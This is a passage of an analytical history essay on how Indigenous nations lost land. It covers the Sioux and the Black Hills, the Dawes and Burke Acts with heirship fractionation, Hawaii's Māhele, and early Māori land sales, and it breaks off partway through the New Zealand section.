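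### The Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868

The Sioux were in a strong bargaining position in 1868 because, under Red Cloud, they had just fought a war to keep settlers off land that an earlier treaty recognized as theirs. They still gave up the right to live outside a reservation and agreed not to oppose the railways, so a historian's 1904 claim that the government conceded everything the Sioux demanded is an overstatement.

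The *Treaty with the Sioux* (1868), usually called the Fort Laramie Treaty, set apart a reservation for the "absolute and undisturbed use and occupation" of the Sioux. The reservation included the Black Hills, and the U.S. Supreme Court later put its size at about 25 million acres. The Sioux could also hunt in a large area outside it while enough bison remained "to justify the chase". A cession of reservation land held in common would be valid only if at least three-quarters of the adult men signed it.

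The government promised food for a much shorter time than other goods. Each person over the age of four who settled on the reservation would get a pound of meat and a pound of flour a day for four years, unless the Sioux could feed themselves sooner. Every year for thirty years, the government would also provide clothing, plus other goods worth $10 for each person who hunted and $20 for each who farmed.

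Officials hoped that the Sioux would soon live by farming. The historian William Hagan, whom the Supreme Court later quoted, found that people on reservations like theirs came to depend on rations faster than the government had expected, while farming lagged. After the four years of rations the government had promised, Congress spent another $2.35 million on food over two years. Many officials and soldiers thought it was better to feed people than to fight them.

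### Gold and the offer of 1875

In the summer of 1874, Lieutenant Colonel George Custer led about a thousand soldiers and wagon drivers into the Black Hills and confirmed that they contained gold. Prospectors followed, and the army tried to keep them out with little success.

The government sent commissioners under William Allison to buy the Black Hills in September 1875. They argued that the army could not stop the settlers and that the Sioux ought to bow to the wishes of the government that fed them. The Sioux asked for $70 million. The commissioners offered $6 million, or a rent of $400,000 a year, which would have been worth $8 million at 5 percent interest if paid forever. The Indian Claims Commission later valued the land at $17.1 million as of 1877, nearly three times the purchase offer and about a quarter of the Sioux price.

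The Sioux refused to sell. In November, President Ulysses Grant secretly ordered the army to stop resisting the miners. In December, officials told Sioux hunters outside the reservation to return by January 31 or be treated as hostile. The treaty allowed the hunters to be there, and their agents had given them permission, but the winter was too severe for them to return by the deadline. The army then attacked them. The Sioux defeated Custer at the Little Bighorn on June 25, 1876, but the army took the horses and weapons of those who later surrendered.

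### How Congress made food conditional

The idea of trading food for the Black Hills predated Custer's defeat. In his annual report for 1875, the secretary of the interior called the rations "a gratuity that the Government is under no obligations to give them". He suggested that Congress consider making future rations depend on the surrender of the gold fields.

In March 1876, a Senate committee proposed a bill to feed the Sioux for up to ten years if they ceded the Black Hills, and to stop feeding them in July 1877 if they had not. Senators removed the deadline after a long debate. Later the House voted to withhold food money until the Sioux gave up their claims outside the reservation, and the Senate wanted to withhold half of it until they also ceded the hills. The two houses were still negotiating when Custer was killed. His defeat may have made the final terms harsher, but both houses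 had already voted to use food to pressure the Sioux into giving up land.

The act of August 15, 1876, provided $1 million for the Sioux for the year ending in June 1877. It ruled out any later money for their food until they gave up the Black Hills, gave up their hunting rights outside the reservation, and accepted a plan for supporting themselves.

A new commission, led by George Manypenny, reached the Sioux in September 1876 with an agreement already written. The commissioners said they had no authority to change its conditions "in any particular". They presented the text only to chiefs and other leading men, and about 10 percent of the adult men signed, far short of the three-quarters that the 1868 treaty required.

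The commissioners were uneasy about what they had done. In their report, which the Court of Claims quotes at length, they criticized the government's treatment of the Sioux and urged it to pay "the full value of the property which was taken". They thought Allison's commission had failed because it could not offer a fair price.

Congress enacted the agreement anyway on February 28, 1877, and recorded in the act that the agreement had been made "pursuant to" the appropriation act of the previous August. The Sioux lost more than 7 million acres and their hunting rights outside the reservation, and gained about 900,000 acres of grazing land to the north. They would receive rations until they could support themselves, but children aged 6 to 14 had to attend school to get theirs, and able-bodied people living on farmable land had to work.

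Representative Boone, who supported the agreement, told the House that the government would even save money on food. Under the agreement, the Sioux would collect the food near the Missouri River, where transport was cheaper.

### A gift or a debt?

The treaty mostly no longer required the rations that Congress threatened to stop in 1876. The Supreme Court dates the end of the treaty's food entitlement to 1872, and the Court of Claims considers it fulfilled by the appropriation for fiscal year 1874. Some people may have had a claim after those dates, because the treaty promised four years of food counted from when a person settled on the reservation. Someone who settled there in 1873 could have argued for food until 1877.

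The United States owed the Sioux the clothing and the yearly $10 or $20. The treaty forbade Congress to withdraw that money for thirty years, and the threat in the 1876 act covered only food. But the commission's instructions were worded less carefully, directing the commissioners to make the Sioux understand that they could "hope for continued appropriations only by full submission". A chief who heard this could reasonably have feared losing the clothing too.

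A donor can normally stop giving food, but the case is different when the donor caused the need and demands land in return for more. The government owed the Sioux undisturbed possession of the reservation and freedom to hunt outside it. Instead, it had stopped keeping miners out, made war on the hunters, and taken horses and guns. Many bison still lived on the northern Plains in 1876, so at that point the war had done more than the loss of the bison to make the Sioux depend on government food.

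The rations had at first replaced part of a shrinking food supply. But the Sioux had not learned to farm, and once they could no longer hunt easily, whoever controlled the rations could demand something in return. In 1875 the Sioux could refuse to sell the Black Hills and still eat, but the Court of Claims concluded that by September 1876 they had to choose between ceding the hills and starving. The commissioners' report mentioned one other possibility, that the 20,000 people at the agencies might join the Sioux who were still fighting.

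An army campaign cost money, but carrying out the threat to end rations would have saved the government more than $1 million a year, unless hunger drove more people into the war.

### Why the Supreme Court called it a taking

By 1980 the government no longer disputed that it had treated the Sioux dishonourably. In an earlier round of the case, the Court of Claims had written that "a more ripe and rank case of dishonorable dealings" would probably never be found in American history. That finding entitled the Sioux to about $17.5 million, including $450,000 for gold that miners had removed, but no interest. Interest was due only if Congress's acquisition of the land counted as a taking under the Fifth Amendment, which requires fair compensation.

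The U.S. Supreme Court decided that question in *United States v. Sioux Nation of Indians* (1980), by eight votes to one. It reasoned that Congress may act as a guardian and exchange a nation's land for something of equal value, as a trustee might sell a house and put the money in a bank, or it may take the land for its own purposes, in which case it must pay. To tell the two apart, the Court asked whether Congress had made a good-faith effort to pay the Sioux what their land was worth. A guardian who made that effort but got the value slightly wrong would owe nothing more.

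The government relied on *Lone Wolf*, a 1903 case in which the Court had presumed that Congress acted in good faith. Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the majority, answered that judges had to examine the historical record instead of presuming good faith. He also pointed out that Congress had at least set a price of $2 million for the land in *Lone Wolf*.

Only the rations could count as an attempt to pay full value for the Black Hills. The act also promised schools and farming instruction, but the government already owed those under the 1868 treaty. The government's lawyers had conceded in the lower court that the extra grazing land was not a significant part of the price. But neither the Manypenny commission nor anyone in Congress had claimed that the food was worth as much as the hills. Boone told the House that the government would feed the Sioux "in consideration of" the land, but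 he did not compare the value of the two.

The government also argued that it had spent about $43 million on rations from 1877 to 1942. The Court instead judged the rations by what Congress thought it was giving in 1877, when it expected the Sioux to support themselves fairly soon.

The government spent the $43 million over 65 years, so it was worth less than that in 1877. If spending was even, its value that year would have been about $12.7 million at a 5 percent discount rate, compared with $17.1 million for the land. Spending was probably heavier in the early years, which would narrow the gap or even close it. But the Sioux had also given up their hunting rights. The Court thought the food was meant to compensate them for losing that way of life, which would mean the government had paid nothing for the hills.

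The award added simple interest at 5 percent to the land's value in 1877:

$17.1 million × (1 + 0.05 × 103 years) = $105.2 million

This matches the "some $105 million" the government's lawyer mentioned to the U.S. Supreme Court at the hearing. Interest therefore made up more than four-fifths of the award. Compound interest at the same rate would have produced about $2.6 billion.

The Indian Claims Commission had intended to subtract the cost of the rations, which could have wiped out the award. Congress prevented this in 1974 by barring deductions for food. A Senate committee explained that the government had deprived the Sioux first of their livelihood and then of their land, and should not be allowed to count the rations as payment for both.

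### Rehnquist's dissent

Justice William Rehnquist objected first to the procedure. The Court of Claims had rejected the Sioux claim in 1942, and in 1975 it held that this decision barred the Sioux from arguing the claim again. In 1978 Congress told the court to hear it anyway. Rehnquist thought that Congress had in effect ordered a new trial, and that only courts may do so. The majority thought the government was giving up a defence, as any defendant can.

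He also preferred the 1942 court's account, in which Congress, unable to keep miners out or reach an agreement, gave the Sioux food and grazing land they needed in exchange for the hills. On the rations, he quoted the lower court's dissenting judges, who had asked, "What else was the money for?" The question is fair, and Boone's speech gives it some support. But a real exchange can still be made under duress, and the 1942 court had presumed that Congress acted in good faith, which was the point in dispute.

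Rehnquist added that it was unfair to judge the officials of 1877 by the views of "revisionist" historians or the morals of another era. This is his weakest argument, because in 1876 the government's own commissioners described its wrongs against the Sioux as "the darkest page of our history".

### The money the Sioux have refused

The Sioux had asked the Court only for compensation and did not dispute Congress's power to break the treaty, so winning the case could not return the hills. Many Sioux feared that accepting the money would amount to agreeing to the sale. Mario Gonzalez, a lawyer for the Oglala, stopped the payment to his nation in 1980, and the Interior Department has since invested the award in trust. Tim Giago, in *A ripe and rank case of dishonest dealings* (2005), wrote that the Sioux demanded some of the federal land in the hills and would never take the money.

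The size of the fund is secret. In 2025 a CNN reporter asked the Interior Department for the balance, and the Oglala Sioux Tribe objected, according to Talli Nauman's *Black Hills still not for sale*. The tribe argued that publishing the figure would lead other businesses to bargain harder with it and encourage individuals to demand payments. Its president, Frank Star Comes Out, suspected an attempt to make the tribe implicitly accept the award. He said the Sioux would "never sell out our holy lands", but he was open to talks about other ways of resolving the claim.

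Nauman reports speculation that interest has brought the original $102 million to more than $1 billion. The blog Interested Party (2026) mentions estimates of nearly $2 billion. Since 1980, the fund would have had to grow about 5.2 percent a year to reach the lower figure and about 6.6 percent to reach the higher one, so either is possible. At $2 billion, it would be almost a quarter of the $8.8 billion that the department's trust bureau manages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Management of Tribal Trust Funds* (2026).

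In 2026 the US Forest Service also signed a memorandum with Sioux leaders on caring for land together. Ryman LeBeau, chairman of the Cheyenne River Sioux Tribe, called it "a step in the right direction" that would help the nations get money to hire their own people for the work.

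## The Dawes Act and the division of reservations into private plots

By the 1880s most Indigenous nations in the United States lived on reservations, where they generally owned the land in common. In 1887 Congress passed the General Allotment Act, usually called the Dawes Act after its sponsor, Senator Henry Dawes of Massachusetts. The act allowed the president to divide reservations into private plots and opened much of the remaining land to settlers. The nations and their members held 138 million acres in 1887 but only 48 million by 1934, when allotment ended, according to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*.

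### From common land to private title

The law, reproduced in the National Archives' *Dawes Act (1887)*, let the president divide any reservation he considered good for farming or grazing. Each head of a family there received 160 acres, each single adult and each orphan 80, and every other child 40. The government doubled these amounts where the land was fit only for grazing. People could pick their own plots, but after four years a federal agent could pick for anyone who had not, so refusing to take part did not stop the division.

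The government then held each plot in trust for 25 years. During that time its owner, the allottee, could live on the land and farm it, but any contract to sell it was void. Afterwards the allottee or their heirs would receive a fee patent, a document that gave them full ownership. They could then sell or mortgage the land, and the state could tax it.

Land left over after allotment became known as surplus. The government could buy it if the nation agreed, and resell it to settlers in tracts of up to 160 acres. The Treasury held the nation's payment at 3 percent interest, and Congress decided how to spend it on the nation's "education and civilization". After the *Lone Wolf* ruling in 1903, Congress no longer needed the nation's agreement to the sale.

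To see how much surplus the formula could create, imagine a reservation of 1 million acres with 400 married couples, 200 single adults and 1,000 children who are not orphans:

(400 × 160) + (200 × 80) + (1,000 × 40) = 120,000 acres

The other 880,000 acres are surplus. Even if all the land were fit only for grazing, 760,000 acres would be left over. The calculation doesn't account for how much land the residents' grandchildren might need.

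The act exempted several nations, including the Cherokees, Choctaws, Chickasaws, Creeks and Seminoles. But in 1893 the president appointed a commission to negotiate with these five nations, and Congress later divided their land too.

### Reformers, settlers and speculators

Many supporters of the act thought they were protecting Indigenous people. The historian Francis Paul Prucha credits its passage to eastern humanitarians, who believed that common ownership held Indigenous people back. They also feared that settlers would overrun the reservations and leave the residents with nothing, and hoped that private title would save at least part of the land. They relied on the trust period to prevent quick sales.

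Supporters of the Dawes Act also wanted the nations to disappear as political communities. The commissioner of Indian affairs wrote in 1887 that the act's purpose was "ultimately to dissolve all tribal relations". President Theodore Roosevelt praised it in 1901 as "a mighty pulverizing engine to break up the tribal mass".

*Property Rights without Transfer Rights* (Dippel, Frye and Leonard, 2020) describes a coalition between reformers and the land speculators and western politicians who wanted to open reservations to white settlers. The historian Frederick Hoxie thinks neither side could have passed the Dawes Act alone.

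The economist Leonard Carlson tested whose interests shaped how officials carried out the Dawes Act. He compared a model in which officials acted as guardians of Indigenous people with one in which they chose to divide the reservations most useful to settlers, speculators and merchants. The second model fitted better, though Carlson still believed the reformers meant well.

The historian E. A. Schwartz, who describes Carlson's test in NADP's *What Were the Results of Allotment?* (2023), doubts that the reformers cared much about farming. They discussed the bill at an 1886 conference at Lake Mohonk, New York. Helping Indigenous people farm came up only once in the 48 pages of minutes, when someone asked Dawes whether allottees would get seed and tools. He answered, "Whether Congress will be liberal enough to set him up, I don't know."

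### The Burke Act and forced patents

In May 1906 the U.S. Congress substantially weakened the 25-year trust period. *An Act To amend section six of an Act approved February eighth* (1906), known as the Burke Act, let the secretary of the interior issue a fee patent early to any allottee he judged "competent and capable of managing his or her affairs". The act protected the land from debts the owner had run up before receiving the patent, but not from new debts or taxes. Traders therefore could not collect old accounts from the land as they had from the Dakota's treaty money.

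By 1920 the Indian Office, the federal agency that ran the reservations, had issued more than 32,000 fee patents covering 4.2 million acres. McMillen (2025), in *I Didn’t Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing*, finds that the office issued about 10,000 of them without the recipients' consent. From 1917 it gave a patent to anyone it classed as having half or less Indigenous ancestry, whether they wanted one or not.

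An allottee had little reason to want a fee-simple patent except to sell the land or borrow against it. In 1912 the agent at Crow Creek, in South Dakota, pointed out that people could use trust land in the same ways as fee-simple land without paying tax on it. He therefore thought that asking for a patent was a sign of incompetence.

Some Indigenous people foresaw that fee patents would lead to the loss of their land. In 1912, 91 Oneidas in Wisconsin petitioned against patents that nobody had applied for. In 1914, James Fast Horse, who lived on the Pine Ridge reservation in South Dakota, warned that if people received fee patents, their land "would melt like snow".

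Tsomah, a Kiowa woman, said in 1928 that she had not wanted the patent but, in her words, "had to take it whether I wanted it or not". She had no money for the taxes and owed other debts, so she sold the land. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax, fell behind on the mortgage while more tax came due, and then sold the land or lost it at a tax sale.

On the Coeur d'Alene reservation in Idaho, Morris Antelope, Anasta Smo and Philip Wildshoe refused their patents and would not pay tax. They argued that the government had promised in their original documents to hold their land in trust, free of tax, for 25 years, and could not end this early without their consent. The local agent told Antelope that every Indian in the country could meet in council for a year without changing the law. Within six months the Interior Department's own lawyer had agreed with Antelope, and in 1923 a federal appeals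 court did too.

The ruling helped fewer people than it might have. Charles Burke, the former congressman for whom the Burke Act was named, was by then commissioner of Indian affairs. He held that anyone who had accepted a patent and then mortgaged or sold the land had given up their rights, though he acknowledged that most people had done this and were now landless. McMillen points out that Tsomah and others like her had complied because officials told them they had no choice.

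### Where the land went

A federal report of 1935 divided the losses by cause. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The Legacy of Allotment on Contemporary Native Agriculture* gives its figures:

| How the land left Indigenous ownership | Million acres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nations ceded it as surplus | 38 | 44% |
| The government opened it to homesteaders as surplus | 22 | 26% |
| Allottees or their heirs sold or lost it | 26 | 30% |

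These figures add up to 86 million acres, slightly less than the 90-million-acre drop from 138 million to 48 million. Surplus land made up 70 percent of the loss, so most of it would have happened even if no allottee had sold a plot.

Allottees still lost a large share of what they had received. The encyclopedia entry *Indian General Allotment Act (Dawes Act) (1887)* puts the total area allotted at about 41 million acres. If both counts cover the same land, more than three-fifths of it was no longer Indigenous-owned by 1934.

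The Burke Act patents issued up to 1920 covered only 4.2 million acres, too little to explain a loss of 26 million acres. Oklahoma probably accounts for much of the difference. Officials there, acting under separate laws, converted all roughly 119,000 allotments of the Cherokees and the four other nations to fee simple, according to Dippel and colleagues.

The Dawes Act caused only part of the decline. Schwartz's figures for NADP cover 47 reservations and similar units that the government had not allotted by 1904. These units had lost more than 37 percent of their land since 1887. Some of the surplus land would presumably have gone to settlers under another law.

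People who bought surplus land usually had to live on it, as homesteaders did. Allen and Leonard think this rule supports their view that the government used settlers to guard against lawsuits over land. To test that view, they classified land cessions in the West as voluntary or involuntary, for example because the government had changed the terms on its own or the nation had openly objected. They compared plots with similar soil, terrain and access to railways. About 78 percent of the plots settlers claimed after 1895 were homesteads, and the rest were cash purchases. The homestead share was 8.4 percentage points higher on land taken without real agreement than on land ceded voluntarily.

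The comparison is useful, but the residence rule on surplus land has a simpler explanation. The Dawes Act's stated purpose for the land was "securing homes to actual settlers", and requiring buyers to live there was an ordinary way to keep out speculators.

### Farming under allotment

Indigenous farming was growing quickly before allotment. Carlson used federal reports from 1877 to 1904 to study 33 reservations and found that farming had grown by more than 5 percent a year on 27 of them. He predicted that allotment would reverse this growth by leading people to lease or sell their land, and census figures from 1900 to 1930 fitted the prediction.

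Schwartz found a more mixed pattern in the Indian Office's statistics and attributed part of it to land quality. Some reservations had enough farmland to give everyone a plot they could farm, but many did not. At Siletz, in Oregon, a sample of 29 allotments covered about 2,320 acres, but modern zoning maps mark only about 340 of those acres as suitable for farming.

| Change from 1887 to 1904 | Land farmed | Grain | Cattle |
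|---|---|---|---|
| Allotted, with enough farmland (13 reservations) | Almost doubled | More than tripled | More than doubled |
| Allotted, with too little farmland (28) | Fell by over a sixth | Fell by almost half | Rose by half |
| Not allotted (47) | Rose | Rose | More than quadrupled |

Schwartz concludes that people sensibly chose not to farm plots that would be unprofitable, and that some raised cattle instead. The statistics are poor, since agents sometimes repeated the previous year's numbers. The statistics also stop before the Burke Act, so farming might have done well on good land until 1904, then suffered once owners started losing that land.

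The later figures are inconclusive. The Indian Office reported that Indigenous farmers cultivated 365,469 acres in 1904 and 890,700 in 1920, but the 1904 figures left out the Cherokees and the four other large nations in what became Oklahoma. If the 1920 figures included them, much of the increase may come from counting more nations rather than from more farming.

In 2017, Indigenous producers received 75.8 percent of farm income on 24 reservations that the government had never allotted, but only 10.8 percent on 49 that it had, according to the Native Lands Advocacy Project. If Carlson is right that officials chose to allot the reservations settlers most wanted, allotment cannot explain the entire gap, because those reservations would probably have attracted more outside farmers anyway.

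John Collier, who became commissioner of Indian affairs in 1933, blamed allotment for severe poverty among Indigenous people and a death rate twice that of white Americans. The comparison is weak evidence about allotment specifically, because Indigenous people had also lost land, game and other sources of income before 1887.

### How a farm comes to have 81 owners

Allotment also created a problem that grew with each generation, as more heirs came to share ownership of the same plot. Few allottees wrote wills, and under state law their heirs inherited equal shares of the whole plot instead of separate pieces. Heirs to a farm off the reservation could sell it and split the money, or one could take out a mortgage and buy out the others, but heirs to an allotment could do neither while the land stayed in trust.

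Suppose a woman receives 160 acres, and she and each of her descendants leave their share to three children. A rancher rents the plot for $1,620 a year.

| Generation of heirs | Owners | Each share, as acres | Each owner's yearly rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 53.3 | $540 |
| Second | 9 | 17.8 | $180 |
| Third | 27 | 5.9 | $60 |
| Fourth | 81 | 2.0 | $20 |

If each heir has three children, the plot has 3⁴ = 81 owners after four generations. With two children each there would be 16, and with four there would be 256. Each of the 81 owns a small part of every acre, so none has two acres of their own to build on. If a majority must approve a new house, an owner who wants to build one needs the consent of at least 40 relatives, some of whom may be hard to find.

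The average trust plot has 13 owners, but some have hundreds. Dippel and colleagues cite a 1987 report on a 40-acre tract with 439 owners on the Lake Traverse reservation, in the Dakotas. A third of them received less than five cents a year in rent, and the owner with the largest share received $82.85.

Before 1934 the government often dealt with shared plots by selling them. Under a 1910 law, the secretary of the interior could give fee patents to heirs he considered competent and sell the land of those he did not. This kept the number of owners from growing, but often took the land out of Indigenous ownership.

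### What the restrictions cost

The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment, partly in response to a critical government-commissioned study called the Meriam Report. The economist Fred McChesney suggests a more self-interested motive, that the Indian Office would have had little left to do if every plot had left trust. The act extended the trust indefinitely on plots still under it and left plots already in fee simple as they were. Many reservations therefore have both kinds side by side.

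Dippel and colleagues used this patchwork to measure how being unable to sell land affected its use. They compared about 42,000 trust plots with 26,000 fee-simple ones, most of them originally 160-acre allotments, and used satellite images to see how much of each plot had crops or buildings. In 2012, crops covered 28 percent of the average fee-simple plot but only 11 percent of the average trust plot.

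Much of that gap arose because fee-simple plots tended to have better soil and flatter ground. Among plots within the same two-mile square, these differences almost vanished, and the gap in crops fell from 17 percentage points to about 4.5.

Agents might also have given fee patents to better farmers, whose descendants might have farmed more under any title. To allow for this, Dippel and colleagues used the year each allottee received a plot. People who were alive when officials first divided a reservation generally received their land at the same time, while those born later had to wait. Each year of delay made a plot 1.8 percentage points less likely to become fee simple before allotment ended. An allottee's year of birth should otherwise have little effect on how people use the land 80 or 100 years later.

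With this method, fee-simple title raised a combined measure of crops and buildings by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect compared with the ordinary variation among trust plots. Most of the gap in crops existed by 1974, but the gap in buildings developed later. The difference between the two kinds of title was more than twice as large on reservations that had a bank or credit union serving Indigenous customers. This suggests that borrowing explains part of the difference, since a bank cannot take trust land if the owner fails to repay. For the same reason, many people on reservations live in mobile homes, which a lender can repossess.

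Dippel and colleagues estimate that fee-simple title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre, or $156,000 to $762,000 for a whole plot. They base this on how land value varies with land use just outside reservations in Montana, Utah and Washington, and do not subtract the cost of the extra fields and buildings.

Satellites can measure crops but not who profits from them. If a white farmer bought an allottee's land cheaply in 1919 and planted wheat, the wheat still adds to the measured benefit of fee-simple title. The study is good evidence that restrictions reduce land use, but much weaker evidence that allottees' families would have been better off without those restrictions.

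### Land that could be sold, and land that could not

The estimated gain from fee-simple title is between 1 and 9 percent of the typical value of land near these reservations. Suppose a trust plot is worth $100 to its owner and would be worth $109 in fee simple. In 1908 the Indian Office found that 60 percent of people with fee patents had lost their land. At that rate, the average owner would gain from a patent only if those who lost their land received at least 86 percent of its fee-simple value. Commissioner Cato Sells wrote in 1920 that owners often sold for "an inadequate consideration".

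The calculation is rough because it applies a modern estimate to the losses of 1908, and it leaves out the value of being able to sell or borrow for reasons unrelated to the land. But it suggests that the restrictions were a reasonable protection at the time, even though they have since become expensive.

Without forbidding sales, the government could have avoided some of the losses by issuing patents only to people who wanted them and keeping the land free of tax. But owners would still have been at risk of losing their land. The early patents went largely to people who had applied for them, although land dealers and corrupt officials had arranged some of the applications. Anyone who offers land as security for a loan also accepts some risk of losing it.

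Sales also affected people who had not agreed to them. Even if an allottee got a fair price, the nation could lose control over a plot in the middle of its reservation. Some nations still own fishing sites that their members cannot reach because private land blocks the way.

Returning plots to the nation avoids both problems, since a nation can use the land without tracking down hundreds of heirs. Dippel and colleagues found that nation-owned land was used only slightly more than allotted trust land overall. But since 1974, buildings have spread on nation-owned land about as quickly as on fee-simple land.

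The United States has paid for some of these returns. Elouise Cobell, a member of the Blackfeet Nation, led a lawsuit over the government's mismanagement of money from individual trust land. The settlement, which Congress approved in 2010, included $1.9 billion for the Interior Department to buy shares in divided plots and transfer them to the nations.

Dippel and colleagues think that either fee-simple title or ownership by the nation would be better than leaving plots in trust, and that each nation should choose. They also suggest a compromise based on a Mexican land reform that began in 1993, which gave farmers full title but let their communities decide whether outsiders could buy. A nation could let its members sell to each other but not to outsiders. With fewer potential buyers, sellers would probably get less and banks might lend less, but the land would stay in the nation.

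## Individual titles in Hawaii and New Zealand

The Kingdom of Hawaii began turning its land into private property almost forty years before the Dawes Act. The kingdom was independent, and its king, Kamehameha III, supported the change. In New Zealand, which became a British colony in 1840, settlers' representatives imposed individual titles on the Māori in the 1860s.

### Land in Hawaii before the division

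Under the old system, nobody in Hawaii could sell land. *Preparing to Be Colonized* (Banner, 2005) describes a hierarchy in which the king allocated land to chiefs, lesser chiefs called konohiki managed it, and commoners farmed it in return for labour and part of their crops. Commoners could pass their rights to their children or move to another chief's land.

A chief could also take land back, though historians disagree about how often this happened. The nineteenth-century Hawaiian historian Samuel Kamakau recalled chiefs who stripped commoners of everything for becoming too prosperous. The missionary William Ellis thought that custom usually protected anyone who did the work they owed.

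Foreigners received land on similar terms. By 1844 the treasury had recorded 125 grants to them, all revocable. They wanted fee simple titles so that they could sell their farms when they left, and they hoped such titles would attract more settlers and investment. Britain asked for these titles in the 1830s and the United States in the 1840s, but the kingdom refused both. According to the minutes of one meeting, the king and chiefs laughed at the request and said, "so they think we are fools". They would agree only to leases of up to 50 years.

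Few Indigenous governments could have enforced such a refusal. Hawaii had a single king, but elsewhere, as Banner points out, buyers could often find one group willing to sell even if its neighbours were not.

### The Great Māhele and the laws of 1850

In 1845 the Hawaiian kingdom set up a Land Commission and later gave everyone with a claim until February 1848 to file it. In the Great Māhele, or division, of early 1848, Kamehameha made more than 240 agreements with individual chiefs, each dividing lands between the chief and himself. He then gave the larger part of his share to the government and kept the rest as a private estate.

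In July 1850 the legislature allowed foreigners to buy land. In August it passed the Kuleana Act, which gave commoners fee simple title to the plots they occupied and improved, and freed them from the labour and crops they had owed. But the act helped only those who had filed claims by the 1848 deadline.

| Owner after the reform | Acres | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chiefs | 1.6 million | 39% |
| Government | 1.5 million | 36% |
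| King | Almost 1 million | 24% |
| Commoners | 29,000 | 0.7% |

The land that commoners received averaged 0.4 acres for each of the roughly 72,000 commoners. They had filed about 12,000 claims, many on behalf of families. Some of those who did not file could not read the notices or lived too far away, and some preferred the old system. Some chiefs threatened tenants who wanted to file. Two months before the deadline, Chief Justice William Lee complained that fewer than a dozen claims had come from the whole island of Hawaii. The legislature refused to give commoners more time but gave chiefs several extensions, the last of which expired in 1895.

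The acreage probably understates how much land commoners could use at first. Beamer and Tong (2016), in *The Mähele Did What?*, found that some chiefs continued to manage their estates in traditional ways and gave the people living there rights to use the land. Argueta Funes (2026) found that in three later disputes over resources, both Hawaiians and foreigners still based their expectations about property on Hawaiian land practices. However, Banner writes that buyers of estates did not have to respect the traditional rights of commoners without titles.

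Commoners had seen this danger. In 1845, people on Maui warned in a petition that foreigners would arrive with cash, while "we have not the means to purchase lands". More than 300 people in Kona and 301 on Lānaʻi also petitioned against selling land to foreigners. When the proposal to allow such sales reached the legislature in 1850, the House of Nobles supported it unanimously, but the elected house at first opposed it.

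### Preparing for a foreign takeover

Some economists think the government's need for money led the king and chiefs to give up a system that had kept foreigners from buying their country. The government had collected taxes in labour and crops, and these shrank as disease killed many Hawaiians and others left farming for trade. Banner accepts that revenue may have mattered, but notes that many other Pacific societies faced similar pressures without adopting private title.

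He argues that the Hawaiian elite expected a foreign power to annex the islands and wanted to keep its land if that happened. Britain had taken New Zealand in 1840, and France had taken Tahiti in 1842. In 1843 the commander of a single British frigate seized Hawaii and governed it for five months before the British government gave it back.

The kingdom's American advisers could have told the king how the United States treated land titles in territory it took over. In Louisiana and Florida, it recognized land grants from France and Spain, but people who held land by Indigenous custom had only the right of occupancy described in *Johnson v. M'Intosh*.

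According to the minutes of his Privy Council, Kamehameha asked in December 1847 which lands a foreign power would respect if it took the islands. Lee answered that the king's private lands would be safe unless he resisted and was defeated. Kamehameha then asked officials to record his estate in the same book as other private land, and government land in a separate book, so that a future ruler would not mistake his land for public property.

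This explains the written titles well, but not the decision to let foreigners buy land. A title that an owner could sell only to other Hawaiians might also have protected the land from confiscation. The elite's wish for money seems to explain that decision better. One of the king's ministers noted in 1847 that Kamehameha wanted to sell and rent land to raise money for himself.

### What the titles protected

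The United States annexed Hawaii in 1898 and respected the private titles from the Māhele, so chiefly families kept whatever land they had not sold. Banner thinks that without those titles, the federal government would have claimed all the land and probably divided some of it into small allotments.

The royal family, by contrast, lost its estate. In 1864 Hawaii's Supreme Court ruled that the king's estate had to pass to the next monarch, and the following year the legislature prohibited its sale. Both decisions made the estate look like public land, which made it easier for a foreign government to seize. The United States took it, and in 1910 the Court of Claims rejected a claim by the last queen, Liliʻuokalani.

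Many chiefs had little cash and sold land soon after the reform. In 1850 Lee reported that lots on the Waikiki plain were selling at auction for an average of more than $100, or about $290 an acre. He also bought a 27-acre mountain farm from the governor of Oʻahu for $2,000, or $74 an acre. These were probably among the most valuable sites in the islands, but the prices show that at least some Hawaiian sellers benefited from competition between buyers. According to a guidebook, Americans owned almost all the sugar plantations by 1874.

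### Preza's challenge

The geographer Donovan Preza argues that the Māhele helped secure Hawaiians' rights in land rather than destroying them (Hiraishi 2017, *Did the Great Māhele Do More Good Than Harm?*). He accepts that Hawaiians lost their land, but not that they lost it under the kingdom. He told Hawaiʻi Public Radio that the decline began when foreigners "overthrew and started to change land law". American and European residents led the overthrow of the kingdom in 1893.

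This seems to conflict with UBC Press's description of a study of Kahana, on Oʻahu. According to that description, 90 percent of Hawaii's land passed into non-Hawaiian "control or ownership" in the fifty years before the overthrow.

Part of the disagreement may come from the word "control", which can cover leased land as well as owned land. The king's estate originally made up almost a quarter of the land, and after 1865 the monarchs could lease it but not sell it. Unless earlier kings had already sold much of it, foreigners could not have owned 90 percent of Hawaii by 1893. Many of them must have been tenants, and a Hawaiian government could have declined to renew their leases.

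Preza is therefore right to separate the Māhele from the overthrow. The king and government together had received about 60 percent of the land, and when the kingdom fell, Hawaiians lost control of whatever remained of that share. But his argument does not account for the chiefs' sales before 1893, which the Māhele and the laws of 1850 made possible.

### Māori commerce and the Crown's monopoly

Māori also wanted to trade with Europeans. Chiefs often let newcomers settle on a piece of land in exchange for goods, but according to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the chiefs thought they were granting particular rights and keeping their own. In the 1840s and 1850s, Māori communities grew wheat, built flour mills and bought sailing ships to trade with other colonies. Knowt's *HIST128*, a set of student notes, attributes the end of this boom to a crash in wheat prices in the mid-1850s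 and to steamships that made the Māori fleet obsolete.

During the same years, the British Crown bought about half of New Zealand, mostly in the South Island, where fewer than 3,000 people lived on 30 million acres. The flour mills were in the North Island, so the people who gained most from the commercial boom were generally not the ones who sold the most land.

The Crown became the only lawful buyer of Māori land in 1840, when the Treaty of Waitangi established British rule. There was a reasonable case for restricting private purchases. In 1839 an agent for the New Zealand Company, a British colonizing firm, claimed to have bought about 20 million acres for goods worth £45,000. When officials examined the company's claim to what is now Wellington, the agent could produce only one Māori witness, who admitted he had no right to sell the land. According to *Conquest by Contract* (Banner, 2000),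 a government commission reviewed private claims to 9.3 million acres and returned 8.8 million to Māori.

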